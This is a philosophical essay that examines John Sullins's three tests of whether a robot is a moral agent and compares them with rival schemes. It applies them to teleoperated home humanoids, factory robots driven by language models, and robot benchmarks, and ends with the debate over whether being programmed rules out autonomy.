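# Autonomy, intentionality and responsibility as tests of whether a robot is a moral agent

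## The three questions and what they mean by a moral agent

A moral agent is something that can itself act rightly or wrongly, and that others can hold to moral duties. The standard example is a healthy adult human. A falling rock can kill, but it is not a moral agent. Neither is a newborn baby, although other people have strong duties towards it. By the mid-2000s, robots were moving from factories into hospitals, homes and wars, and several philosophers asked whether a machine could be a moral agent.

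In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher John Sullins proposed three questions to put to any robot. Roughly, these are whether it acts without someone else controlling it, whether it behaves as if it meant to do good or harm, and whether it behaves as if it had a duty to somebody. If all three answers are yes, Sullins counts the robot as a moral agent, whether or not it is conscious or a person.

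The article exists in two versions. The first appeared in December 2006 in *Ethics in Robotics*, a special issue of the International Review of Information Ethics. The revised version, *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2011), is chapter 9 of *Machine Ethics*, a collection that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson edited for Cambridge University Press. The text on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, is the later version, since Sullins cites work from 2009 in it and replies to a critic who does not appear in the 2006 text. The three questions and the rule for combining them are the same in both. One of the smaller changes softens the thesis a little. Sullins first called the robot itself a possible location for moral agency, then changed this to "a certain amount of" moral agency in the revision.

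### Agents, patients and persons

The counterpart of an agent is a patient, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* defines as the person, group or thing that an action affects. A moral patient, more narrowly, is something that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Most people think a cat is a moral patient because tormenting it for fun wrongs it, but they don't think the cat has moral duties to mice.

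The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders thought it barely possible for something to be an agent without being a patient. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, a chapter of the same 2011 volume, they remark that such a being would have to resemble Aristotle's God, who affects the world and is never affected by it. That leaves two options: agents and patients are the same things, or agents are a smaller group among the patients. Sullins's view fits the second. He gives a robot that passes his tests moral rights as well as responsibilities, and he thinks some things that fail them still deserve consideration.

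"Person" is harder to define. In this debate the word usually means a being with the inner life and standing of a normal adult human, and writers who use it tend to have consciousness, subjectivity or free will in mind. Sullins does not define it, which is awkward because much of his case is that a moral agent need not be a person. He is answering an objection he calls obvious, that only persons are moral agents and robots are not persons. He accepts that today's robots are not persons and doubts that robotics will challenge the notion of personhood for some time, so he has to reject the claim that only persons can be moral agents.

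His argument, pieced together from across the article, is roughly that nobody can demonstrate free will in a strong sense, real intentions, a mind or a soul in other humans, yet people still hold one another responsible. A standard that humans cannot be shown to meet is therefore a bad standard for robots, and the right one should rest on what an observer can see in the interaction.

This argument shows that proof of an inner life is too much to ask for, but not that an inner life is irrelevant to what a moral agent is. People might take each other's behaviour as good evidence of an inner life. The view Sullins opposes also remains popular. Semler (2025) describes a common version, in which an agent must be consciously aware of certain features of a situation because only that awareness gives it the knowledge that moral responsibility requires.

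### The tool model and the guide dog

Sullins begins by asking whether a nurse's duties to patients, and rights in dealing with them, carry over to a robot that takes over the job. One possible answer is that any appearance of morality is an illusion that a humanlike body or clever programming produces in the onlooker. Another is that the situation is pseudo-moral, meaning that it is partly moral but the robot lacks something a full moral agent has. A third, which Sullins sets out to defend, is that the situation is novel but still a real moral situation.

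The ordinary way of thinking about technology, which Sullins calls the user, tool and victim model, leaves no room for a robot to be a moral agent. Somebody uses a tool, the tool harms somebody else, and we blame the user. If a robot is a tool in this sense, all the praise and blame for what it does belong to the people who design and use it. Sullins finds the model "much too anaemic" ("much too simplistic" in the later version) and offers the guide dog as a counterexample.

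Sullins argues that if technology is the manipulation of nature to human ends, then domesticated dogs are technology, since humans have bred them for their own purposes for millennia. They are also rather like the robots that engineers hope to build, which would be intelligent, trainable and made to do our bidding. Yet a guide dog does not fit the role of a tool in the model. The trainer, the dog and the blind person share bonds of affection, and when things go well people praise both the trainer's skill and the dog, which Sullins thinks is right. He concedes that no robot of 2006 or the near future was as capable as a guide dog, but some already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer.

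Sullins supports the analogy with two reasons for thinking the dog itself praiseworthy, but neither clearly shows that the dog is a moral agent. The less controversial reason is that a thing that performs its function well has a moral value equal to that of the actions it makes possible. This applies equally to a good white cane, which is clearly a tool. The other reason is that dogs have wants, desires and a welfare of their own, which gives them a claim to moral rights and "possibly some meagre moral responsibilities". Wants and welfare are the usual reasons for calling something a moral *patient*, and Sullins presents the responsibilities only as a possibility.

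But praising a dog is different from holding it to duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who was at fault and who deserves punishment, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what somebody is obliged to do. Praise for the dog is backward-looking, and some of it is simply a training method. If the dog leads its owner into traffic, people question the trainer and the school, and few people would say that the dog had broken an obligation. Sullins treats dogs this way later in the article, where he compares robots in police work and war to guard dogs and assigns most of the praise or blame to their owners and operators. The analogy therefore shows that "tool" is too crude a category to cover every technology, but it does not establish that a robot is a moral agent.

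Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, raises a different objection to comparing robots with guide dogs. Balogh accepts that a guide dog has some moral responsibility but denies that a robot could, because a dog has dispositions before any human intervenes, while people engineer a robot's behaviour from the start. Whether an engineered origin rules out autonomy is a large and separate question. Balogh also moves quickly from Sullins's claim that the dog is praiseworthy to the claim that it is partly responsible, but that step needs an argument.

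### Four positions on robots as moral agents

Before giving his own tests Sullins surveys the field and finds four positions in it.

- *Not yet.* Daniel Dennett held that robots are not moral agents now but could become them. What they lack is higher-order intentionality, that is, beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires, a condition he explains through HAL, the murderous computer of fiction.
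- *Never.* Selmer Bringsjord argued that a robot can do only what its program makes it do, and illustrated the point with a laboratory robot named PERI. Bernhard Irrgang reached the same verdict on the ground that responsibility requires subjectivity, which he thought no robot could attain unless it was a cyborg.
- *Only robots.* Joseph Emile Nadeau claimed that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only something running on a strictly logical theorem prover could do so. Humans have no such apparatus, so the first truly moral agents on earth would be androids.
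- *Agency without minds.* Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed to set free will and mental states aside and to call something a moral agent if, on a suitable description, it is an agent and can do good or evil.

Sullins says that he builds on Floridi and Sanders. That puts him on one side of what became the main divide in the subject. Behdadi and Munthe call the two sides the "standard" and the "functionalist" conceptions of moral agency: roughly, one asks for a mind of the right kind, and the other asks what the system does. (They also think the debate has got stuck in this opposition and become "practically inert".)

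Sullins is closer to Dennett about timing, though, than his list suggests. He says that a robot nurse able to pass all three tests was not yet available when he wrote in 2006, so his answer on full moral agency was also "not yet". He and Dennett disagree about what machines still needed to become full moral agents.

### The questions and the rule for combining them

In Sullins's words, the questions are these:

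1. "Is the robot significantly autonomous?"
2. "Is the robot's behaviour intentional?"
3. "Is the robot in a position of responsibility?"

Sullins uses autonomy, intentionality and responsibility in weaker senses than a philosopher would expect. He uses autonomy as engineers do, to mean that no other agent or user directly controls the machine. A robot whose remote human operator makes its important decisions, which he calls a telerobot, therefore fails the autonomy test. An autonomous machine that also succeeds at its own goals and tasks has what he calls effective autonomy, and the better it succeeds, the more agency he ascribes to it. Behaviour counts as intentional if it is so complex that an observer is forced to explain it by a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. The actions only have to seem deliberate. A robot is in a position of responsibility if it fills a social role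 that carries duties and its behaviour makes sense only on the assumption that it "believes" it has them. Sullins explicitly allows these beliefs to be merely apparent, provided they move the machine to act when it meets a moral problem.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, gives Sullins's terms their ordinary philosophical meanings when it summarises his tests. It defines autonomy as the capacity for self-government and intentionality as the "aboutness" of conscious states, but a robot could pass all of Sullins's tests without having either.

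Sullins holds that a robot is a moral agent if the answer to all three questions is yes when they are viewed "from a reasonable level of abstraction". A level of abstraction, an idea he takes from Floridi and Sanders, is a chosen set of features used to observe and describe a system. Even a human being shows no agency when described as moving limbs and electrical signals, but does when described at the level of everyday dealings, and perhaps a robot does too. Sullins does not say what makes a level reasonable, beyond pointing to the level at which the agents in question interact.

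Sullins's three conditions are best read as each necessary for full moral agency and together sufficient for it. His rule states only that answering yes to all three questions is enough, but he calls the conditions "requirements" in the title of the section that introduces them, and he denies that a care robot which falls short would be a full moral agent. Some of his sentences, taken alone, suggest a weaker test. Under autonomy, he writes that a machine has moral agency when its agency causes good or harm in a moral sense, though he immediately adds that autonomy is not sufficient. Under intentionality, he writes that a machine which acts harmfully or beneficially in a seemingly deliberate way is a moral agent. If either sentence were the whole test, the remaining questions would be unnecessary.

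In the article's conclusion, Sullins says that even the modest robots of his day were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction, though not at every level. He therefore uses "moral agent" in a stronger and a weaker sense. A robust or full agent passes all three tests and, he suggests, should look autonomous from many points of view. An agent "of a sort" qualifies only when described favourably. Anyone who quotes Sullins as holding that existing robots are moral agents should say which sense he means.

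Sullins never applies the three questions to his own example of a guide dog. No one steers the dog from moment to moment, which suggests autonomy, and people explain its behavior by what it wants and means to do, which suggests intentionality. Responsibility is more doubtful. The dog's role carries obvious responsibilities, but training and attachment seem to explain its conduct without any belief that it has a duty. If so, the dog that Sullins used to argue against the tool model is not a full moral agent by his own tests.

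### Machines that pass only some of the tests

Sullins notes that bacteria, animals, ecosystems, computer viruses and simple artificial-life programs are all autonomous in his sense, so autonomy alone does not set a robot apart from them. He says one might credibly argue that such things deserve moral consideration, but nobody can credibly demand that they take on the responsibilities of a capable adult or claim that they have an adult's rights.

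Sullins says that a machine that is autonomous and behaves intentionally, but does not grasp its role well enough to pass the responsibility test, deserves some consideration. People would need a good reason to destroy it or inhibit its actions, but they would not have to treat it as an equal. He adds that nobody should employ such a machine as if it were a full moral agent.

Sullins here treats a robot that fails a test of agency as a moral patient, something that people could wrong, because it is autonomous and appears to act with purpose. He does not explain why those two features should make it a patient, and it is not obvious that they do. The usual reason for not harming an animal is that harm is bad *for the animal*, and Sullins has said that his tests do not require the robot to have any experience.

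Sullins is more cautious about blame. He argues that as long as machines are only partly capable of moral decisions, the most significant moral question is whether to own and operate them, and those who decide to do so bear most of the responsibility. In the later version of the article, he also uses this point to answer the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had objected in 2007 that Sullins's position "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". Sullins replies that it will be some time before we meet machines we recognise as moral equals, but that we must grant them that status as soon as they deserve it, and that until then owners and operators carry most of the blame. This reply addresses the machines of the time, but not a robot that passes all three tests, for which Arkin's objection would be strongest.

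Sullins also thinks it is logically possible, though unlikely soon, for a robot to be more autonomous than most humans, with clearer intentions and a finer sense of responsibility. He thinks such a robot's moral status might exceed ours.

### Other proposals of the period

Three other schemes from the same few years cover much of the same ground. Floridi and Sanders proposed one. Asaro (2006) proposed another in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Sullins's article. The third is a 2006 classification by the philosopher James Moor, which he restates with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

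| Proposal | What it looks for | Inner life required? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullins | Autonomy, apparent intention, apparent sense of duty | No | Three tests, all to be passed |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability, and actions that can be good or evil | No | Criteria applied at a stated level of abstraction |
| Moor | Ethical effects, built-in safeguards, ethical reasoning, or full ethical agency | Only for full ethical agents | Four kinds |
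| Asaro | Growing ability to make moral decisions | Perhaps, for full moral agency | A continuum |

Floridi and Sanders require less than Sullins does. They call a system interactive if it can respond to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state. They and Sullins therefore mean different things by "autonomy". A remotely piloted drone that adjusts some of its own settings unprompted might be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it would fail Sullins's first test because a pilot makes the decisions.

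The larger difference concerns responsibility, which Floridi and Sanders separate from morality altogether. They set a threshold on what can be observed of an agent's actions, and call the agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. In a passage that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, they call an agent *accountable* for something morally assessable if the agent is its source, and *responsible* only if the agent also has the right intentional states. This allows animals and organisations to be moral agents. Sullins also looks only at observable behaviour, but he requires a robot at least to appear to have intentions and responsibility. His notion of a moral agent is therefore much closer to the ordinary one, in which an agent is something we can hold to its duties.

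Moor's scheme starts lower than the others. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, and a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time can be one. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks that it is paying out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in various situations and work out what to do, or at least acts as if it had general principles to apply. Only *full ethical agents* have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent. They give an autopilot as an example of an implicit ethical agent and say that one can doubt whether it is an agent at all.

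Moor and Sullins disagree about a robot that reasons well about ethics but is not a person, and they could do so even if they agreed on every fact about its behaviour. Moor speaks of robots becoming "persons and thereby full ethical agents", so for him this robot is an explicit ethical agent but not a full one. He says that such robots "would not have rights, and could be repaired" when they go wrong. If the same robot passed Sullins's three tests, it would have rights, and people would need a justification for sending it for repair against its apparent wishes.

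Asaro objects to drawing one line between amoral things and moral agents. He places children between the two, since they cannot sign contracts and the law does not hold them fully responsible for what they do. He imagines robots progressing in a similar way, first making decisions that merely have moral weight, then reasoning with an ethical system that people have built in, then learning new ethical lessons for themselves. He does not consider even the learning robot a full moral agent. Full moral agency might require consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, or the ability to evaluate one's own ethical system, but Asaro does not commit himself to a list.

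Sullins's grades of moral consideration allow for some of this, but he still asks us to decide whether a robot is a moral agent. Asaro thinks deciding too early does harm, because if people call a robot a moral agent before it is one, those who act through it can avoid answering for what they did. He would therefore begin with legal liability, which already covers corporations and other agents that are not individual humans, and which can assign responsibility for a robot's actions before anyone has settled what moral agency is.

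## Which system is being judged, and is anyone controlling it?

Before applying Sullins's questions to a robot, an assessor has to decide what counts as the robot. This was usually easy in 2006, when a robot vacuum ran its own small program on board. It is harder now because a humanoid on a production line may run two AI models at once, a company employee may remotely steer a humanoid in a home, and one language model can drive many kinds of machines. The assessor could judge the body, the software, a whole fleet, or the robot and its human staff together, and the verdicts may differ.

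### A robot vacuum at two levels of abstraction

The owner of a robot vacuum and the engineer who designed it describe it at different levels of abstraction because they observe different features. The owner observes where it goes, whether the floor is clean and when it returns to its charger. The engineer observes sensor readings, a stored map and the rules that turn both into motor commands. Suppose the vacuum gets stuck under the sofa on Monday and steers round it on Tuesday. The owner will probably say that it has learned. The engineer may see only that it added the sofa to its map, as a fixed rule makes it do after every collision.

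Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be able to change the rules by which it changes state. The vacuum seems to do this at the owner's level but not at the engineer's, so it could count as an agent for the owner and not for the engineer, without either person being mistaken.

Sullins's autonomy test depends less on the level, because a machine passes as long as nobody else controls it, and the vacuum picks its own route on either description. But the result changes when a level leaves out the controller. If a teenager is steering the vacuum by phone from the next room, a visitor who observes only the vacuum and the floor will think it is autonomous, while someone who can also observe the phone's signals will not.

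This matters because Sullins concludes that robots are moral agents when "there is a reasonable level of abstraction under which we ..." that they have autonomous intentions and responsibilities. One favourable level is enough, so only the word "reasonable" excludes bad levels. He suggests looking at the level on which the agents interact, but that would not exclude the teenager's vacuum, since the visitor interacts only with what is in the room.

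A reasonable level has to include at least whatever the question is about. For the autonomy test, that means the source of the robot's decisions, wherever it is. Sullins could accept this and still hold that the tests should rest on what people can observe, because a remote operator can be observed, though not by someone who is in the living room with the robot.

A deeper worry is that agency might belong to our descriptions of things and not to the things themselves. According to *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critique of Floridi and Sanders, the two hold that moral agents are essentially systems viewed at a particular level of abstraction. If that is right, two people who disagree about whether a robot is a moral agent may only be describing it differently. An assessor can reduce this problem by justifying the choice of level and making it before looking at the robot's behaviour.

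### The user's view and the designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against the conclusion that Floridi and Sanders drew from them. They distinguish the user's view of an artificial agent (LoA1) from the designer's view (LoA2). The designer sees a table that controls what the agent does next in each situation. The agent may be able to modify none of this table, some of it, or all of it.

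The designer can tell these agents apart even if a user might not be able to. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that, at the designer's level, an agent with an unmodifiable table differs from a human being. They conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They then consider an agent with a fully modifiable table that learns and has intentions in a sense suited to machines, and so meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that the designer of this agent still has a strong moral responsibility.

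It isn't clear why the designer's view should outrank the user's. Humans also show no agency when described at a low enough level, and nobody takes that as proof that they aren't moral agents. The argument works only if a moral agent must be able to revise whatever governs its behaviour. That condition is plausible, but it isn't one of Sullins's tests, and a machine with a fixed table could pass those if it behaved in the right way. The claim about designers is less of a problem for Sullins, because he already says that programmers are "somewhat responsible but not entirely so". Whether the designer's influence leaves the robot any autonomy is a separate question.

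The idea of a table is also hard to apply to a robot that a language model drives. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes at a task, and the firm kept only the files that the model wrote during them, such as notes and code. It then scored the model on ten new scenes, starting each from a fresh copy of those files. Practice did not change the trained model, but if the table includes the files, the model had rewritten a good part of it. Whether the agent has a modifiable table therefore depends on whether the files are part of the agent.

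### Groups, fleets and one model in many bodies

When a machine works with other machines or with software, Sullins says we should raise the level of abstraction to the group and ask the three questions about it. If the group is autonomous, it gets the praise or blame, much as a group of humans acting together would.

The rule gives a sensible answer for a trial that Google DeepMind ran with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, in which Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, sorted parts. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the model that moved the robot's arms and hands. A different model, Gemini Robotics ER, handled the workflow, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Neither model sorted the parts alone, and the robot would not have moved without them, so the natural thing to judge is the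 body together with both models.

The rule is too generous when applied to robots and the people who work with them. Sullins writes about machines and software, but his reasoning doesn't exclude people from the group. A remote-controlled robot and its operator act in concert. Together they pass the autonomy test because the operator is autonomous, and they would pass the other two tests because of the operator too. Any remote-controlled machine could therefore become part of a moral agent. An assessor who judges robots and people as one group should ask whether the group would still pass if the people only set the task. If it would not, its pass depends on the people's abilities.

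Sullins does not explain whether a robot inside an autonomous group keeps any agency of its own, in the way that a committee's chair can be blamed along with the committee. It is also unclear how anyone would hold the group to account. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, which cites Sullins as someone who would attribute responsibility to autonomous systems themselves, finds it hard to understand what holding even a single robot responsible could mean in practice. It would be harder still to understand what this could mean for a fleet that gains and loses machines every week.

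One language model could drive many robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page advertises an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". To decide whether such robots form a group, it helps to ask whether they exchange anything. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes different machines, including Apollo 2 and the Franka F3 Duo, that communicate and hand parts of a task to each other. They are acting in concert, so the group rule applies. The scored runs in the Artificial Analysis test were not a group, even though they used the same model, because each started from the same files and nothing that happened in one run carried over to the next.

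The comparison with nurses is limited, though, because a fault in the model is likely to recur in every robot that runs it. The best system to judge for a particular act, such as dropping a plate, is probably the robot's body together with the run of the model that was controlling it, but for a general tendency to drop plates it is the model.

The choice of unit can decide the result of the autonomy test in advance. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration in which a Gemini Robotics model replaced the person who normally drives the company's robot Spot with a tablet. The model gave high-level directions, Spot's own software worked out the details, and the staff supplied only a to-do list. Spot on its own is then a telerobot with a software operator, but if the unit includes the model, nobody is directing it beyond the list. *Robot-Use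 Agents*, a post on language models that use robots as tools, calls this kind of control "puppeteering", which suggests that the unit is the robot alone.

Sullins requires an autonomous robot to make decisions with its "own programming", but he does not consider programs that run on a distant server and also control other robots. In such cases, it seems better to judge the robot and the server program together as one system. The autonomy test is meant to determine whether a decision belongs to the machine or to a person who is already responsible for it, and treating the program as the robot's controller does not identify any such person. It would also be odd if a robot could lose its autonomy because its computer was moved from its chest to the basement.

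Whichever unit the assessor chooses to judge, the record should list its parts and how they are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Success on those tasks should be attributed to both the model and the controller.

### Telerobots, part-time telerobots and operators on standby

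After settling which system to judge, the assessor can ask whether anyone is controlling it. Sullins's examples of telerobots include the Mars rovers, deep-sea exploration robots and the Predator drone. He argues that because humans take part in all the major decisions, they also supply the moral reasoning, so the praise or blame goes to the designers, programmers and users. He expected that telerobotic nurses might come next. The Robot Report has since proposed something close to this, a fleet of humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities, with workers miles away providing "the brains".

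Sullins gives two accounts of control. The first is that a robot is autonomous if no other agent or user directly controls it. The second is that it must make at least some of the major decisions about its actions. These accounts can classify the same robot differently, as the Mars rovers show. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer a rover from moment to moment. They send a plan and the rover carries it out. Yet Sullins calls the rovers telerobots (remotely controlled robots), which makes sense only if autonomy depends on who makes the major decisions.

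That account is also more useful for a *moral* test, provided that "major" means morally important. Freeing a jammed gripper involves very little moral decision-making. But an operator who decides whether the robot should leave an injured person to fetch help has made nearly all the morally important decisions, even if the robot plans every step of the walk.

Sullins adds that the robot must not be "temporarily behaving as" a telerobot. The home humanoid NEO, which the company 1X sells for $20,000, is a good test case. When orders opened in October 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported that every chore still required a remote human operator, who would see inside the home through the robot's cameras. According to 1X's order page, *NEO Home Robot*, NEO does the chores it knows, and the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through the rest. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by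 the end of 2026* noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. As late as 25 October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

NEO is a telerobot for at least some of its work, though these accounts do not establish how much. It clearly fails the autonomy test while an Expert is guiding it, but an hour later it might fold a shirt unaided and pass. If passing all three tests confers a moral status, it would be strange for a robot to lose that status whenever an operator took over and regain it when the operator let go. Sullins seems to conflate whether a robot *can* act without an operator with whether it *did* so this time. If somebody grabs your arm and swings it into a vase, you are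 still a moral agent even though breaking the vase was not your action.

1X also presents the Expert sessions as a way for NEO to learn, which is a common method. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interviewee explains that somebody operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and that a model trained on those demonstrations can then do the task. An operator's past movements may therefore shape what the robot does later, but that does not make it a telerobot, because the test is whether someone is controlling the robot at the time.

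Robots whose operators could step in but don't are harder to classify, and Sullins does not discuss them. Such a robot is in much the same position as a learner driver whose instructor has a second brake pedal. The learner is still driving, and running a red light is the learner's act, though we may also blame the instructor for not braking. If the robot waits for approval before each important step, however, the operator makes the decision too, even if approval consists of saying nothing for five seconds. As a rough check, the robot was not under direct control if it would have done the same thing with the operator out of the room. Onlookers may blame the robot in either case, but their reaction is not evidence of who decided.

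### Does more skill mean more agency?

Sullins ascribes more agency to robots that have more "effective autonomy." This merges two things that vary separately: how independent a robot is and how good it is at its job.

The table gives an invented log for two household robots over one week. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Invented log | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 100 |
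| Completed with no operator help | 45 | 60 |
| Completed only after operator help | 50 | 0 |
| Failed despite operator help | 5 | 0 |
| Failed with no operator help | 0 | 40 |

Robot A completed 95 of its 100 tasks and Robot B completed 60, so a customer would prefer A. But an operator took part in 55 of A's tasks and none of B's, so B was far more independent. The closest measure to Sullins's effective autonomy is the share of all tasks that a robot completed without help, which is 45% for A and 60% for B. By that measure, B has more agency even though it fails more often.

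The log may also be misleading about how reliable Robot A is on its own. A succeeded at 100% of the tasks it did alone, but perhaps only because the operators left it the easy ones and took over whenever something looked difficult. They may also have stepped in too early, in which case A could have managed some of the other 55 tasks alone. Finding out would require assigning tasks at random to the assisted and unassisted conditions, or keeping the operators out for a while. The log also counts freeing a gripper and making a life-or-death choice as one intervention each, so an assessor would need another column for what the operator decided.

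Published figures from November 2026 cover only part of such a log. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, on production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers with a success rate of 96%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reported that the robots worked autonomously, but also that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. Neither it nor Gasgoo reports how often people intervened. The trial is good evidence that the robots could do one narrow job in a proof of concept, but weaker evidence of how independently they did it.

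The robot in the Artificial Analysis test is closer to Robot B. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, through ten household and light industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. (Astra's headline score is higher, at 71.0, because the firm gives credit for partial progress.) Performance varied widely between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

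Results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported results on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for two-armed robots. The company XDOF runs each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before.

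Hardly anyone would accept that greater skill makes a person more of a moral agent. A clumsy surgeon is as much a moral agent as a brilliant one, and we may hold the clumsy one to account because the operation went badly. If agency did grow with skill, these numbers would measure it. Astra would be more of an agent than Fable 5.2 because it is better with a conveyor belt, and the agency of OpenAI's models would have more than doubled in two months.

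Sullins is right that some competence is necessary. If a machine almost never did what it was apparently trying to do, an observer could not work out its goals, and it would be hard to call its effects its own actions. But this supports a threshold rather than a scale, and the threshold should apply to the kind of action in question. A robot that plays the piano perfectly but cannot load a dishwasher is competent enough to be answerable for its piano playing, at most. In all these tests, people set the tasks, so a high score shows that the robot achieves other people's goals, and a very obedient telerobot would do that equally well.

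An assessor can therefore report independence and success separately for each kind of task, and use success only to check that the robot is competent enough to count as acting. The report also needs a date and a software version, because both results can change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five robot benchmarks and counted the tasks that the best system finishes in at least four out of five attempts. These made up 43% of all tasks in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Independence can change even faster, since an update that teaches a robot a new chore can immediately remove the need for an operator on that chore.

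## Does being programmed or designed rule out autonomy?

A robot vacuum runs without an operator, but somebody wrote its program, and many people would say that this alone prevents it from being autonomous in any sense that matters morally. Writers often treat two versions of this objection as one. The first is that the program determines what the robot does, so it could not have done anything else. The second is that people designed the robot, so its aims are really theirs. The usual reply, that forces outside our control shaped us too, answers the first version much better than the second.

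### PERI and the globe

Bringsjord used his laboratory robot PERI to illustrate the objection. As Sullins reports it, PERI holds a globe, and its program makes it either keep hold, which represents doing something good, or let go, which represents doing something bad. Bringsjord's argument is a dilemma:

1. Either the program settles whether PERI drops the globe, or a random element in the program does.
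2. If the program settles it, the choice belongs to the people who wrote the program.
3. If a random element settles it, PERI may surprise its programmers, but PERI has not chosen anything.
4. So PERI never chooses freely.
5. A moral agent needs a will of its own, so PERI is not a moral agent, and neither is any other robot that works this way.

Philosophers have long worried that the same dilemma applies to people. If we replace "program" with "brain and upbringing", it seems that no person chooses freely either, unless an action can be neither determined nor random.

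Perhaps the dilemma leaves out acting for a reason, though Bringsjord did consider something like it. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020), which defends Bringsjord's conclusion, describes a second experiment in which PERI did whatever a theorem prover showed to be advisable. A theorem prover is software that derives conclusions from premises by strict logical rules. Simon argues that humans were still running PERI, because they had built the prover. But a robot that drops the globe only when it can prove that it should is not acting at random, and its programmers may not know in advance what it will prove. That leaves only the objection that other people designed the software it reasons with.

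It is also unclear whether PERI would pass Sullins's autonomy test. He asks whether a robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers as well as from its operators and users. A robot can be autonomous from an operator by acting without the operator's control, but it is less obvious what autonomy from a programmer would be, since the programmer usually isn't involved when the robot acts. One sensible reading is that the programmer must not already have made the decision. On that reading, PERI fails in the simplest version of the demonstration, because the only morally important decision was whether to hold or drop, and the programmers made it when they wrote the program. PERI is then much like a telerobot whose operator sent the command in advance. But this doesn't show that every programmed robot fails, and it is much harder to judge a robot that has to weigh circumstances its programmers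 never considered.

### Are people programmed too?

Sullins replies to Bringsjord that socialisation is also a kind of programming. Culture, education, environment and brain chemistry produce our beliefs, goals and desires, so if Bringsjord is right, "we are not moral agents either". Sullins concludes that strong free will is a red herring. Because humans may lack it as well as robots, he is reluctant to make it a condition of moral agency.

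This is a good reply to the dilemma, but it does not show that PERI is autonomous. If humans are moral agents, and if causes they did not choose determine what they do, then being determined in this way cannot disqualify PERI. But outside causes also determine what a thermostat does, and nobody concludes that a thermostat is as autonomous as a person. Someone who doubts that humans have free will could accept the comparison and conclude that neither people nor robots are moral agents.

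*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a series of cases that the philosopher Derk Pereboom uses to argue in this way. In the first case, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, and as a result he decides to kill White. In the second, they program Plum in advance to behave as they intend. In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies, and in the fourth he gets them in an ordinary deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for what they do.

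Sullins makes the same comparison between programming and upbringing, but he starts with humans. The philosopher Michael McKenna also goes through Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, and he is more careful about what this achieves. He says that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and should therefore be undecided about him. If the cases really don't differ, the inquirer should also be undecided about the manipulated Plum. By the same reasoning, Sullins's comparison may give us a reason not to rule out autonomy in robots, but it gives us no reason to conclude that they have it.

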